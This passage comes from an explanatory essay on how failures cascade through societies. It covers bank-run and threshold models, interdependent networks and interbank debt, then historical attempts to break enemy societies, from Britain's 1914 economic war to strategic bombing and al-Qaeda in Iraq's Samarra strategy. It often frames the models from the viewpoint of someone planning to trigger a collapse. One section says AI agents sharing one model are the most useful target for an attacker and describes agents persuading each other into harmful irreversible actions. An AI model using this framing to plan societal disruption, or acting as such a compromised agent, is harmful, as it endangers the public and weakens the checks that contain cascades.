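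A deposit guarantee works only for the deposits it covers, and it did not cover most of the money in Silicon Valley Bank, which failed after a run in 2023. It must also protect what people fear losing. The Cato Institute's *Modeling the Legend* argues that Diamond and Dybvig's model fits American banking history badly, and cites Wigmore's work on the panic of 1933. On that account, people withdrew money from banks they thought sound because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted gold, so a promise to repay them in dollars would not have helped much.

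Diamond and Dybvig's model does not predict when a run will happen, since calm and panic are both possible every day. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin addressed this with **global games**, models in which each person has slightly different and imperfect information about the situation. In an example with invented numbers, a depositor who waits ends up 1 better off than one who withdraws if the bank survives, and 3 worse off if it fails. The bank's strength is the share of withdrawals it can survive, and each depositor has only a rough private estimate of it.

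A depositor whose estimate leaves the choice finely balanced cannot tell whether other people's estimates are a little higher or a little lower. It follows mathematically that every share of withdrawals, from none to all, should seem equally likely to that depositor. If the bank can survive 60 per cent withdrawals, its chance of survival then looks like 60 per cent, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. If it can survive 80 per cent, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. Waiting and withdrawing are worth the same at 75 per cent, which is the threshold below which banks suffer runs.

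In this model, panic still destroys banks that could have survived, including one able to lose 60 per cent of its deposits, but it no longer happens at random. This leaves little for a planner to do, because a bank's strength determines whether it fails, with or without a rumour. That fits the idea that slow weakening matters more than the trigger. However, the result depends on people relying mainly on their private estimates. Morris and Shin showed that if public news is precise enough compared with what people know privately, calm and panic can both become possible again, and a public event might then decide between them.

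### Thresholds on a network

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else, but most people respond mainly to the few they know. Duncan Watts's *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002) gives each person, or **node**, a set of neighbours whose behaviour they notice. A node switches from "off" to "on" when a large enough fraction of its neighbours are on, and then stays on.

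When a cascade has just begun, hardly anyone has more than one neighbour who is on, so it can grow only through people whom a single neighbour can tip. Watts calls these people **vulnerable**. A person with k neighbours is vulnerable if their threshold is no more than 1/k. With a threshold of 18 per cent, someone with five neighbours is vulnerable because one neighbour is 20 per cent of them, but someone with six is not, because one neighbour is only about 17 per cent.

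Very large cascades, which Watts calls global, become possible when:

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

In this formula, pₖ is the share of people who have k neighbours, ρₖ is the share of those people who are vulnerable, z is the average number of neighbours, and Σ means adding up over every value of k. Someone with k neighbours is at the end of k links, so a link is more likely to lead to a person who has many neighbours. If that person is vulnerable, they can pass the change on along their other k − 1 links. The condition holds when each link leads, on average, to more than one new link from a vulnerable person. If everybody has five neighbours, for instance, more than a quarter of people must be vulnerable.

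The condition fails when people have too few neighbours or too many. Whitney explains in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* that the network falls into separate pieces when people have fewer than about one neighbour each. When they have too many, most people have enough neighbours who haven't changed their behaviour that one neighbour changing makes no difference.

Watts found that just inside the upper limit, nearly every shock dies out at once because it meets people whom one neighbour cannot move. Very occasionally, a shock reaches the connected group of vulnerable people and spreads through all of it. People who had resisted one active neighbour now have several, so they give way too, and the cascade takes in almost the entire network. This happened once in a set of 1,000 trials in which people had about six neighbours each on average. Someone who watched 20 shocks to that network would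 have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing them all die out, and would probably conclude that the network was very stable.

A shock that starts a global cascade looks the same beforehand as one that doesn't. In sparse networks, the people with the most neighbours are much more likely than average to start a global cascade. They have no such advantage near the upper limit of connectivity at which global cascades can occur, where the cascades are largest. A wider range of thresholds makes a network more prone to global cascades, while a wider range in the number of neighbours makes it less prone to them after a random shock.

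Watts did not have the data to say which real systems behave like this. He used random networks, which he describes as a first approximation. In his model, people never change back, and no government or anyone else steps in to stop the spread. The near-total cascades therefore show how far a change could spread if containment had already failed, but not how often containment would fail.

### Opinions that people hide

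The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. In *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989), he distinguishes the political views people hold privately from those they express in public. He calls misrepresenting one's views under social pressure **preference falsification**. A person who hates the government may cheer it in the street because lone critics get into trouble, and will stop pretending only when public opposition is large enough. A government that most people hate can therefore seem secure even if a minor shock would bring it down.

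Kuran finished that argument before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and in *Now out of Never* (1991) he applied it to their fall. He argued that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of the regimes and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

The arithmetic resembles that of Granovetter's riot, but here people have a reason to hide the facts a forecaster needs. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that if people's preferences had been written on their foreheads, anyone could easily have seen that the Romanov dynasty was about to fall. According to a blog summary of *Now out of Never*, people who join a movement late often claim afterwards to have been opponents all along, which makes the warning signs look clearer to historians than they were.

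*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation to study what makes such cascades more or less likely. It treats institutions as "stabilized sets of expectations", which helps explain how a government or currency can be reliable for decades and then change in days.

Tom Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that observers can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising. Until then, a nation of secret opponents looks just like a nation of contented citizens. He asks how the theory applies to Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy, where no internal uprising succeeded. People may have been hiding their opposition and no suitable shock came, or they may have believed in the regime. Kuran would accept that hidden opposition and real support look alike, since that is how he explains why revolutions surprise people.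 But this similarity makes the theory very hard to test, because the theory is compatible with both a revolution and decades of quiet.

### Organisation and power

Slee's other main complaint is that cascade models leave out trust, shared identity and the work of organisations. He thinks these have dropped out of the theory because they are hard to put into a network, unlike information passing between individuals, and not because anyone has shown that they don't matter. He describes his essay, a blog post, as "amateur rumination", but he is right about the omission. For example, a general who changes sides may bring an army, but Granovetter's model gives every rioter in the square equal weight.

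The revolutions of 1989 show why this matters. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Germans and Hungarians give particular credit to reform-minded communists in Hungary, whose opening of the Iron Curtain gave East Germans a way out. Those officials had more influence than their number alone would suggest, because they had the power to open a border. The British oil companies had a similar influence in September 2000, when they made little effort to get their tankers past the pickets.

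Slee also doubts the usual assumption that there is safety in numbers. Governments may ignore a small protest and feel forced to crush a large one, and he points out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. Granovetter had described a similar case, in which a cautious person might join a riot when half the crowd has joined and leave when it passes 90 per cent, for fear of reprisals. With enough people like that, the riot may never settle at any size, and his simple equation no longer applies.

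Some models include an organised group. In one, by the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a revolutionary vanguard commits violence in public before everyone else decides whether to rise up. He assumes the violence affects people only through the information it conveys, so the vanguard's role is narrow. Real movements also hold meetings, raise money and keep people from leaving. A planner with an organisation could therefore do more than most of these models allow, but so could the government, which usually has the larger organisation.

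### Measuring thresholds in advance

The models show that a tiny trigger can produce a very large result. To use this deliberately, someone would have to find out beforehand that a particular population was close to tipping. Granovetter says that thresholds are difficult to measure with confidence before people act. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019), in *#MeToo As A Revolutionary Cascade*, thinks that people's true preferences and thresholds are probably impossible to observe under an oppressive government, and that even someone who could observe them would be unable to foresee who will influence whom.

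Pollsters can uncover some hidden opinions with list experiments, which ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. However, knowing people's opinions doesn't reveal their thresholds, meaning how many others must act before they join in. Of two people who hate a government equally, one may march with a dozen others while the other waits for half the city. Researchers can control the conditions in laboratory tests of critical mass, which a later section describes, but outside the laboratory the risks people face change from week to week, and their thresholds may change too.

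Granovetter reports an attempt by David Dozier to predict a real cascade from thresholds. Dozier had records of when each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning, between 1964 and 1973. He worked out from 18 of the villages how women's thresholds depended on their circumstances, then used the results to predict what happened in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods when circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many almost exactly right.

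So some prediction is possible, at least for a slow and mostly harmless change in similar villages. But Dozier worked with records of a change that had already happened, and he could not have measured some of the circumstances before it began. Somebody planning a bank run or an uprising would need comparable records of many earlier ones, and would have to assume that people's thresholds had not changed since. Granovetter warns against that assumption, because a person's threshold is specific to a situation and may be different in the next riot.

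## Mathematical models of how failure passes between organisations

In the models of riots and bank runs, trouble spreads because people respond to what other people do. Failure can also spread between organisations without anyone copying anyone else, because each organisation relies on something that another supplies. A hospital that loses its electricity, for example, has to cancel surgery. Physicists and economists have modelled this kind of spread too, and their results give some idea of how large a trigger would have to be.

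### Four ways for organisations to depend on each other

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the dependencies between infrastructures such as power and transport into four kinds. The same four kinds exist between institutions.

Physical interdependence means that each side needs the other's material output. For example, a power company may burn coal that arrives by rail, while the railway runs on the company's electricity. Cyber interdependence means that each side needs the other's information, as a stock exchange and the clearing house that settles its trades do. Geographic interdependence means only that one local event could damage both sides. A flood could reach the data centres of two rival banks, for instance, though neither bank's failure would cause the other's. Course material from Penn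 State quotes the original example, a bridge that carries traffic, power and optical fibre.

Logical interdependence covers every other tie, and it mostly arises from human decisions. For example, banks often hold their own government's bonds, while the government guarantees the banks' deposits. If investors lose faith in the government, its bonds lose value, which weakens the banks. The government may then have to pay out on its guarantees, giving investors another reason to doubt it.

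A societal chain reaction spreads largely through logical ties, the kind that modellers understand least. Petit and Lewis complain in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (2016) that analysts put these ties in a catch-all category of "human factors" and rarely include them in assessments. The field grew out of engineering and security, where people had little reason to collect data on budgets, rules or management. *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2024) still described how to quantify such ties as under-explored. The best-known mathematical model of interdependence therefore leaves out human decisions.

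### Two networks that keep each other running

That model comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), which *Nature* published in 2010. The model has two networks with the same number of nodes. In the paper's example, one network is made up of power stations and the other of the computers that control them, but a node could be any organisation. Links join nodes at random within each network, and every node also has one partner in the other network.

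A node needs two things to work. Its partner must be working, and it must belong to the core, the one very large connected group in its own network. The cascade then goes as follows:

1. Some nodes in the first network fail at random, and their partners in the second network fail with them.
2. The losses cut other nodes in the first network off from its core, so these fail too.
3. Their partners fail, which cuts off more nodes in the second network.
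4. Those failures pass back to the first network, and so on until a stage comes that cuts nobody off.

One equation gives the result. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial loss, k the average number of links per node, and M the share of nodes still working at the end. For a single random network:

M = p(1 − e^(−kM))

Here e^(−kM) is the chance that a node has no link to the core, so the bracket is the chance that it has at least one. In the coupled pair, the node's partner needs a link to its own core as well, so the bracket comes in twice. If both networks have the same k, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to:

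M = p(1 − e^(−kM))²

The single network keeps a core if p is greater than 1/k, while the pair needs p to be at least about 2.4554/k. (The abstract of the 2009 version has 2.445, apparently a misprint, since solving the equation gives 2.4554.) With four links per node, the single network survives until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent.

Their stage-by-stage equations show how sharp this limit is. The table gives the percentage of nodes still working in two pairs with k = 4, one that starts by losing 35 per cent of its nodes and one that starts by losing 40 per cent.

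| Stage | Initial loss of 35% | Initial loss of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65 | 60 |
| 1 | 59 | 53 |
| 2 | 51 | 43 |
| 5 | 47 | 34 |
| 10 | 46 | 27 |
| 14 | 46 | 11 |
| 15 | 46 | 0 |

The pair collapses abruptly because a small core cannot sustain itself. When M is small, the chance that a node has a link to the core is roughly kM. In a single network, halving the core therefore halves that chance, and the core can shrink smoothly to nothing as losses mount. In the pair, a node needs a link to the core on both sides, so halving the core cuts the chance of having both to a quarter. The smallest core that can last is 1.2564/k, or 31 per cent of nodes when k = 4, and a slightly larger initial loss reduces it to nothing.

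Between stages 5 and 10, the doomed pair loses less than two percentage points per stage, so an observer might well think the worst was over. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by two of the model's inventors, describes this slow period as an opportunity to stop the collapse, because a small amount of repair could be enough.

The initial loss in this example is far too large to count as a small trigger. A small loss causes collapse only when the links are already sparse. If each node has 2.5 links on average, the pair collapses after losing 2 per cent of its nodes, while a single network would survive until it had lost 60 per cent. But 38 per cent of the nodes in that pair would be out of action even before the initial loss. This fits slow weakening better than a clever plan.

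Valdez and colleagues report that in networks whose nodes have physical locations and depend on partners far enough away, damage to one area can, under some conditions, spread through the whole system. The damaged area must exceed a certain size, but that size does not grow with the system. Of the results from these models, this is the closest to a small trigger with an unlimited effect. Nobody has shown that a real group of institutions meets those conditions.

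Hubs, the nodes with very many links, help a single network survive random losses but make two networks that depend on each other more vulnerable to them. A hub fails when its partner in the other network fails, and that partner can be poorly connected, as a national bank might depend on a small software supplier. For a given average number of links per node, a network with a few hubs also has more nodes with hardly any links.

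The collapse is milder if some nodes can run without their partners, perhaps because they have batteries or paper records. A small core can then survive on one side only. Valdez and colleagues report that in random networks, once the share of dependent nodes falls below a critical level, the core shrinks gradually instead of vanishing. Making the best-connected nodes independent helps more than choosing nodes at random. The benefit is less certain for networks laid out on a map. In one such model, where partners could be any distance apart, the collapse stayed abrupt however few nodes were dependent.

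### Banks that owe each other money

Debts between banks are a simpler tie, and economists had long disagreed about whether more of them make banks safer. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that the answer depends on the size of the shock. In its model, each bank must pay outsiders, such as depositors, staff and the tax authority, before it pays other banks. A bank that is short of money pays the other banks less, which may leave them short too.

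In an invented example, ten equal banks each have 1 to spare after paying outsiders. Each also owes other banks a large sum and is owed the same amount by them. One bank then loses 6, which uses up its spare 1 and leaves it paying its creditors 5 less than it owes. If it owes money equally to all nine other banks, each loses about 0.56, which its spare 1 covers, and no other bank defaults. If the banks form a ring, where each owes everything to the next, the second bank loses the full 5, covers 1 and passes on a shortfall of 4. Five banks default, including the first, before the loss is fully absorbed.

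Now suppose the loss is 15, more than the 10 that all the banks together have to spare. If the first bank owes money to all nine others, each of them loses about 1.56 at once, more than it can cover, and all ten default. If the banks are instead split into two groups of five, with no debts between the groups, the loss can't reach the second group and its five banks survive.

| Who owes whom | Defaults after a loss of 6 | Defaults after a loss of 15 |
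|---|---|---|
| Each bank owes the next, in a ring | 5 | 10 |
| Every bank owes every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 5 |

In general, dense links are the safest arrangement when the loss is below n(a − v) and as bad as the ring when it is above, where n is the number of banks, a is what each normally earns and v is what each owes to outsiders. Acemoglu and colleagues take this as support for a 2009 conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England that highly connected financial systems might be "robust-yet-fragile".

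A planner who wanted to use dense links against the banks would need to cause a loss larger than their combined spare money, or wait until earlier losses had used up most of it. The model leaves out central bank lending, which could raise this threshold during a crisis.

Separate groups are not a complete remedy either. They do worse than the dense network after the smaller loss. After the larger one, they leave depositors and other outsiders 10 short, compared with 5 in the dense network, because fewer banks share the loss. The model also leaves out bank runs. Depositors in the second group might see what happened to those in the first and withdraw their money, even though no debt connects the two groups.

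Banks also have little reason to choose the safest arrangement. In an earlier working-paper version, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013) argued that banks consider the harm their failure would do to their immediate creditors, but not the harm further along the chain.

### Many AI agents built on one model

Organisations can also fail together because they all use the same thing. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply this idea to AI agents, which are systems that act for their owners, for example by moving money or changing records. Both work for the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They ask what happens when many firms' agents run on the same underlying model.

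They divide the harm an agent does into harm from its own mistakes, which are independent of other agents', and harm from a shock that hits every agent at once, such as a bad update to the shared model. In their example, an agent's own mistakes cause 0.15 units of harm on average, and there is a 3 per cent chance of a shared shock that causes 1 unit of harm per agent. The expected harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18.

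Regulators care more about bad outcomes, so Nagaraj and Lee look at the average cost in the worst 5 per cent of cases. With enough agents, individual mistakes average out at 0.15, but the shared shock does not average out. It happens in 3 per cent of all cases, and so in three-fifths of the worst 5 per cent, which raises the average cost there to 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. Going from a thousand agents to a million does not change that figure. An insurer has the same problem if every house it covers is on one flood plain.

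Faults can also pass from agent to agent. Suppose each agent has links to c others on average and passes a fault along each link with probability q. If cq is below 1, a fault that starts in one agent soon dies out. Above 1, it may spread to a share S of all the agents, where:

S = 1 − e^(−cqS)

This is the equation for a single random network with no initial loss, except that here the links spread failure instead of keeping nodes alive. A large outbreak reaches 80 per cent of agents when cq = 2 and 31 per cent when cq = 1.2. S is also the chance that a fault starting in a random agent becomes a large outbreak, so when cq = 1.2, about seven in ten such faults would not become one.

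Dividing the agents into groups that cannot affect each other limits how far a fault can spread. With cq = 2 and a fault that starts in one place, eight groups cut the largest outbreak from 80 per cent of all agents to 10 per cent. An attacker who could start a fault in every group could still reach 80 per cent. Separate groups also don't help against a bad update that reaches all of them directly. Using different models helps against both spreading faults and bad updates, because fewer agents share any one fault and a fault in one model may not work on another.

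Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only two measures lower the shared risk from irreversible actions: removing agents' permission to take them, and reducing the share of agents exposed to the same shock. In their example, each agent has a 50 per cent chance of taking such an action during a shared shock and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, an average of 30 per cent of agents take it. If only half the agents were exposed to the shock, that average would be about 16 per cent. Detecting the action afterwards doesn't lower the risk in their model because they assume detection always comes too late. Many financial mistakes can be reversed, and Nagaraj and Lee agree that monitoring works for those.

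Agents on different models could still fail together if they influence each other. One agent might persuade another to take a harmful action without exploiting any flaw in its software. In one example, technical links alone give a safe value of 0.8, but persuasion adds 0.4, for an unsafe total of 1.2. The two values can be added only if a persuaded agent can spread the fault through both technical links and persuasion. If it can only persuade others, only the larger value, 0.8, counts, and the same agents are safe.

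Agents might also copy each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this alone creates a shared risk, even among agents that have no model, software or data in common. Using different models does not reduce this risk, and dividing the agents into separate groups reduces it only slowly. But Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents defer to each other more under stress, and no experiment has tested this.

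This is the most useful of these mathematical models to someone planning an attack. A person trying to start a bank run has to guess how thousands of strangers will react, whereas a person with access to a widely used AI model can study one copy and learn something about every copy. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared model becomes a more attractive target as more agents use it, if the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents but the resources needed for the attack do not. The developer can also test the model in advance and correct a fault in every copy at once.

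Nagaraj and Lee stress that all the numbers in this example are invented. They point out that the chance of a shared shock is the most important figure and the hardest to estimate, because a whole history might contain only one failure across all agents, or none. Overall losses would not show the cause either, because a shared fault, a fault that spreads and agents that copy each other can all produce the same record of losses, although they need different remedies.

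### From the models to real institutions

Real networks differ from random graphs in ways that can reverse a model's result. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, a node cut off from the core fails at once. Parts of a real power grid can keep running when cut off, and engineers sometimes split a grid on purpose to stop a cascade. Motter and Yang (2017) report in *The unfolding and control of network cascades* that line failures on 2 July 1996 broke the western North American grid into five islands and cut off more than 2 million customers. Under the model's rule, every island but the largest would have lost power. Valdez and colleagues say that the model does not apply directly to power grids and their control systems, which served only as an illustration.

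The effect of a link between networks depends on what happens when it breaks. Connecting more power stations to control computers makes the grid more fragile if a station stops whenever its computer does, but more robust if the station can carry on without it. Motter and Yang conclude that links between networks can make cascades larger or smaller, and that the effect is probably specific to each system. Simulations are also sensitive to small errors in the data. Valdez and colleagues name the lack of real data on connected networks as one of the field's main problems, and a planner or regulator would have the same trouble.

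Managers improvise when something they depend on fails, but these models keep each node's dependencies fixed. The convoys that got Scottish tanker drivers back to work in September 2000 were improvised. Some later models include a form of repair. In one that Valdez and colleagues describe, workers restore failed pairs of nodes at the edge of the surviving core, and the whole system recovers if each attempt is likely enough to succeed. But improvisation has limits, because organisations may turn to the same backup supplies. If every hospital in a region switches to diesel generators on the same day, they all need the same fuel lorries.

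Governments can change the rules during a cascade. Debts are fixed in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, but a government can guarantee them, postpone them or take over the bank that owes them. Such interventions usually help contain the cascade, but they can also do harm. If a government closes three banks for a week, depositors at every other bank have a reason to worry. None of these equations includes this logical tie.

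The models also don't estimate deaths. A bank that defaults still has its buildings, its staff and most of its records, and a new owner might open it the next morning. A result of zero in the coupled networks means only that no large connected group is working. How many of the people who relied on it would die depends on how much food, medicine and clean water they had, and on how long repairs took.

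Some models let failed nodes recover. In one that Valdez and colleagues review, a network of limited size switches back and forth between a state in which most nodes work and one in which most do not, so a collapse need not be permanent. But the stages of a cascade have no fixed duration. The same equations could describe fifteen stages that pass in an afternoon, with repairs finished by the weekend, or fifteen that leave a country without working supplies for a year.

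## Deliberate attempts to break a society through its institutions

Mathematical models can show how a failure might spread, but a planner has to deal with officials, merchants and soldiers who change their behavior once trouble starts. Since 1900 several governments and at least one armed group have tried to bring down an enemy society from within, or historians have said they tried. Their plans followed the four links: a trigger, spread, failed containment and lasting damage. Enough evidence survives to compare the results with what the planners expected.

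### Britain's economic war on Germany in 1914

In 1870 wheat cost 58 per cent more in Liverpool than in Chicago. By 1913 the difference was under 16 per cent, because merchants with telegraphs and steamships could buy wherever wheat was cheap. They could also order it shortly before it was needed, so Britain's stocks shrank from months of supply to weeks. British firms owned much of what this trade relied on, including the largest merchant fleet, the main cable networks, the insurance market at Lloyd's and the London banks that financed trade even between foreigners.

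The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, planned to use this position to defeat Germany quickly. Epstein, Brobst and colleagues (2014) set out and endorse his argument in *Roundtable Review*. The outbreak of war would frighten markets everywhere, and Britain would then make things worse for Germany by cutting it off from ships, credit, insurance and cables. An Admiralty paper of 1908 predicted "unemployment, distress, &c., and eventually bankruptcy". The German government would have to make peace or face social upheaval. Britain would suffer less because it could keep its own access to the system. On Lambert's account, the prime minister and eight other senior ministers approved the idea in December 1912 and authorised the Admiralty to begin as soon as war broke out.

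The financial shock came before Britain had acted. Roberts counts crises in about 50 countries in *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July, four days before Britain declared war, and stayed closed for five months. London's accepting houses, which guaranteed the bills that financed foreign trade, could not collect from their customers abroad. According to NatWest Group's *August 1914*, just eight of them were a combined £50 million short, more than three times the gold coin left in the Bank of England.

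The Treasury extended the August bank holiday to four days, let debtors postpone payments, issued £1 notes to replace gold coins and guaranteed the Bank of England's purchases of doubtful bills. Public support for the banks came to about £200 million, or 9 per cent of GDP, and Roberts notes that no major bank failed.

Britain's own measures added to the disorder. To stop trade with the enemy, cable censors banned codes and abbreviations and required full names and addresses. Messages became two or three times as long and overloaded the cables, and the government soon relented.

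The most dangerous damage was in the United States. Southern farmers had borrowed to grow their cotton, and without ships they could not sell it and repay their debts. The Treasury Secretary feared that the country would default on its foreign debts for lack of foreign exchange. President Woodrow Wilson, with elections three months away, tried to put German ships sheltering in American ports under the American flag. British bankers and shippers also wanted their business back. By the end of August the British cabinet had begun to relax the campaign, and an order in October 1914 let goods through to neutral ports, from which they went on to Germany. Lambert believes that within six months British banks were financing most of this traffic.

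Several historians deny that Britain ever had a plan of this kind. Strachan (2018), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Great Britain)*, writes that Lambert has argued "selectively" from one strand of thinking about blockade. Strachan holds that the nearest thing to a naval war plan was the War Book, a set of legal and financial instructions for government departments, and that Maurice Hankey, the official who compiled it, expected a long war.

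In *Failing to Prepare for the Great War*, Matthew Seligmann goes further and argues that Britain had no grand strategy at all. The admirals hoped that attacks on German trade would anger the German public until the German fleet had to come out and fight. The chief of the naval war staff told Winston Churchill as much in March 1913. Seligmann also stresses that the admirals showed no great alarm in May 1912, when they gave up their plan for a close blockade of German ports, the strongest form of economic pressure available, and fell back on searching neutral ships for war goods, which they knew to be weaker. They would surely have been more alarmed if they had meant to win the war through economic pressure.

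Lambert's best reply is that ministers gave the Admiralty more authority in advance than it seems to have needed to lure out a fleet. Ministers and admirals may have wanted different things from the same measures. If Seligmann is right, 1914 is not an example of a planned cascade, but it is still good evidence about how cascades spread and stop.

The war itself triggered the shock, which spread quickly to Britain, its friends and neutral countries as well as to Germany. No planner could confine it to Germany. Both sides contained the damage. Germany stopped redeeming its banknotes in gold, opened public loan offices and fought on for four years. Britain's campaign lasted only a few weeks, so nobody can say what it would have done if Britain had kept it up. The slower blockade that replaced it accounted for at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption. Most of the fall came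 from the collapse of Germany's own farm output, which happened because the government had mobilised too much of the economy for war.

### Bombing and the collapse that did not come

After the First World War, some airmen thought they could break a society directly. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet expected bombing to spread fear to cities that no aircraft had yet reached. In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints, he asked what authority could keep order and production going under such a threat. He predicted "a complete breakdown of the social structure", after which the people would rise up and demand an end to the war. His theory assumed that fear would spread between cities and that authorities would fail to contain it, but he offered little evidence for either assumption.

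Instructors at the American Air Corps Tactical School developed a different theory, the "industrial web". They reasoned that an economy's factories, power stations and railways depended on one another, so bombers could disable the whole by destroying a few key points. One of their examples was a 1936 flood in Pittsburgh that shut down a factory that made a special propeller spring, which held up much of the country's aircraft production. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, the doctrine was meant to cripple production, not to break civilian morale. But the two aims could overlap. General Henry Arnold wrote in 1941 that the most economical way to bring a big city to its knees was to destroy its power stations.

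British officials took the danger to morale seriously. Richard Titmuss describes their forecasts in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), part of the official history of the war. In 1937 planners expected a German air attack to kill 600,000 people in 60 days. In 1938 a group of London psychiatrists warned that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, or three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions within six months.

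The Blitz, the German bombing campaign of September 1940 to May 1941, killed about 43,000 civilians. Titmuss found no sign of an increase in insanity during the war. Suicides fell, and recorded drunkenness dropped by more than half. People were frightened, and after heavy raids on Plymouth and other towns, thousands walked into the countryside every evening to sleep, but most came back in the morning.

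A British government survey of Hull and Birmingham in 1942 found no evidence of panic in either town. That spring, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, nevertheless cited signs of strain in Hull when he argued for bombing German workers out of their homes.

The bombing of Germany was a much harder test. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official inquiry, reported in 1945 that Allied aircraft had dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. It estimated that the bombing had killed at least 305,000 German civilians, wounded 780,000 and made 7.5 million homeless. Its interviewers found that morale suffered and people lost confidence in victory and in their leaders, though morale was not much worse in the most heavily bombed towns than in moderately damaged ones. But people kept working for as long as they had the means to, and they did not revolt.

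Part of the reason was the Nazi police state, which made open opposition extremely dangerous. Families that lost their homes also became more dependent on the authorities for ration cards, blankets and housing. Kuran's distinction between private opinion and public action fits this case well, because bombing changed what many Germans thought without giving them a safe way to act on it.

The industrial web theory has a better record than Douhet's, though not as a way to cause great harm with a small attack. American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in 1943 because so many machines needed bearings. On 14 October they lost 60 of the 291 aircraft sent. German managers drew on stocks, moved machinery and redesigned equipment to use fewer bearings, and the Survey found that the attacks had no measurable effect on essential war production. German arms output kept rising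 until July 1944, when it peaked at about three times its early 1942 level.

The German economy did eventually collapse. The Survey reported that output from Germany's synthetic fuel plants fell from an average of 359,000 tons a month before the main attacks of 1944 to 24,000 tons that September. It judged that attacks on railways and canals, which stopped coal from reaching factories and power stations, did most to cause the collapse. But 72 per cent of all the bombs dropped on Germany fell after 1 July 1944, while Allied armies were advancing from both sides. The Allies had to bomb the same plants and rail yards repeatedly because crews kept repairing them.

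The Survey thought the planners had missed a weak point in the power system. Germany had been short of electricity from the start of the war, but the Allies never made the power system a main target. Attacking it might have brought the collapse sooner. Nobody can test that now, and the planners had been just as confident that ball bearings were a weak point.

### Panic and its absence

Disaster sociologists' findings on panic largely match those of the wartime surveys. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the field, defined panic in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people ignore their usual ties to others. He thought people in danger panic only if they believe they are about to be trapped, feel powerless to prevent it, and feel that they can depend on nobody else.

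Lee Clarke reviewed about fifty years of such research in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and found that panic is rare. People in burning buildings and wrecked towns usually help each other, starting with those they know. When fire killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977, many of the staff led out the guests they had been serving.

Deadly crushes do happen. In August 2005 about 950 Shia pilgrims died on a bridge in Baghdad after a rumour spread that a suicide bomber was among them. The pilgrims had nowhere to go, which fits Quarantelli's conditions for panic, although people can die in a packed crowd even if nobody loses self-control.

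This research is strong evidence against Douhet's view. It is much less relevant to bank runs or petrol queues, which calm people can cause, because the incentives are different. Two strangers in a smoke-filled corridor can both get out, and each may need the other's help to find the door, but two depositors at a bank with money for only one of them are rivals, however decent they are. A plan that relied on terror would probably fail, and one that relied on self-interest would be more plausible.

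Officials who fear public panic can also weaken containment. Clarke and Caron Chess suggest in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that such officials may withhold information or overreact. When they withhold bad news, people who would have coped with it have to guess, and may trust the next announcement less.

### Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Samarra shrine

In a letter that American forces obtained in January 2004, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of what became al-Qaeda in Iraq, proposed attacking Shia civilians and leaders until the Shia struck back at Sunnis. He called this "dragging them into the arena of sectarian war". Iraq's Shia majority was gaining power after the American invasion, and he complained that most of the Sunni minority were doing little about it. He thought that Shia reprisals would frighten Sunnis and that they would then have to turn to fighters like his. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader,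 Ayman al-Zawahiri, doubted in a 2005 letter that ordinary Muslims would ever accept attacks on Shia civilians, but Zarqawi declared all-out war on the Shia that September.

On 22 February 2006 an explosion destroyed the golden dome of the al-Askari shrine in Samarra, one of the holiest places in Shia Islam. The blast itself killed nobody. No group claimed it, but Iraqi and American officials blamed al-Qaeda in Iraq. Within hours crowds and militiamen were attacking Sunni mosques and killing Sunnis. Estimates of the number killed in the first few days range from a few hundred to more than 1,300. Shia clerics appealed for restraint, the government imposed a curfew, and after about a week the worst of the violence seemed to be over.

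It was not. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles civilian deaths from press and official reports, has monthly totals that give these rounded averages:

| Period | Civilians killed per month |
|---|---|
| March to May 2005 | 1,150 |
| November 2005 to January 2006 | 1,390 |
| March to May 2006 | 2,010 |
| June to August 2006 | 2,920 |
| March to May 2007 | 2,720 |
| October to December 2007 | 1,150 |

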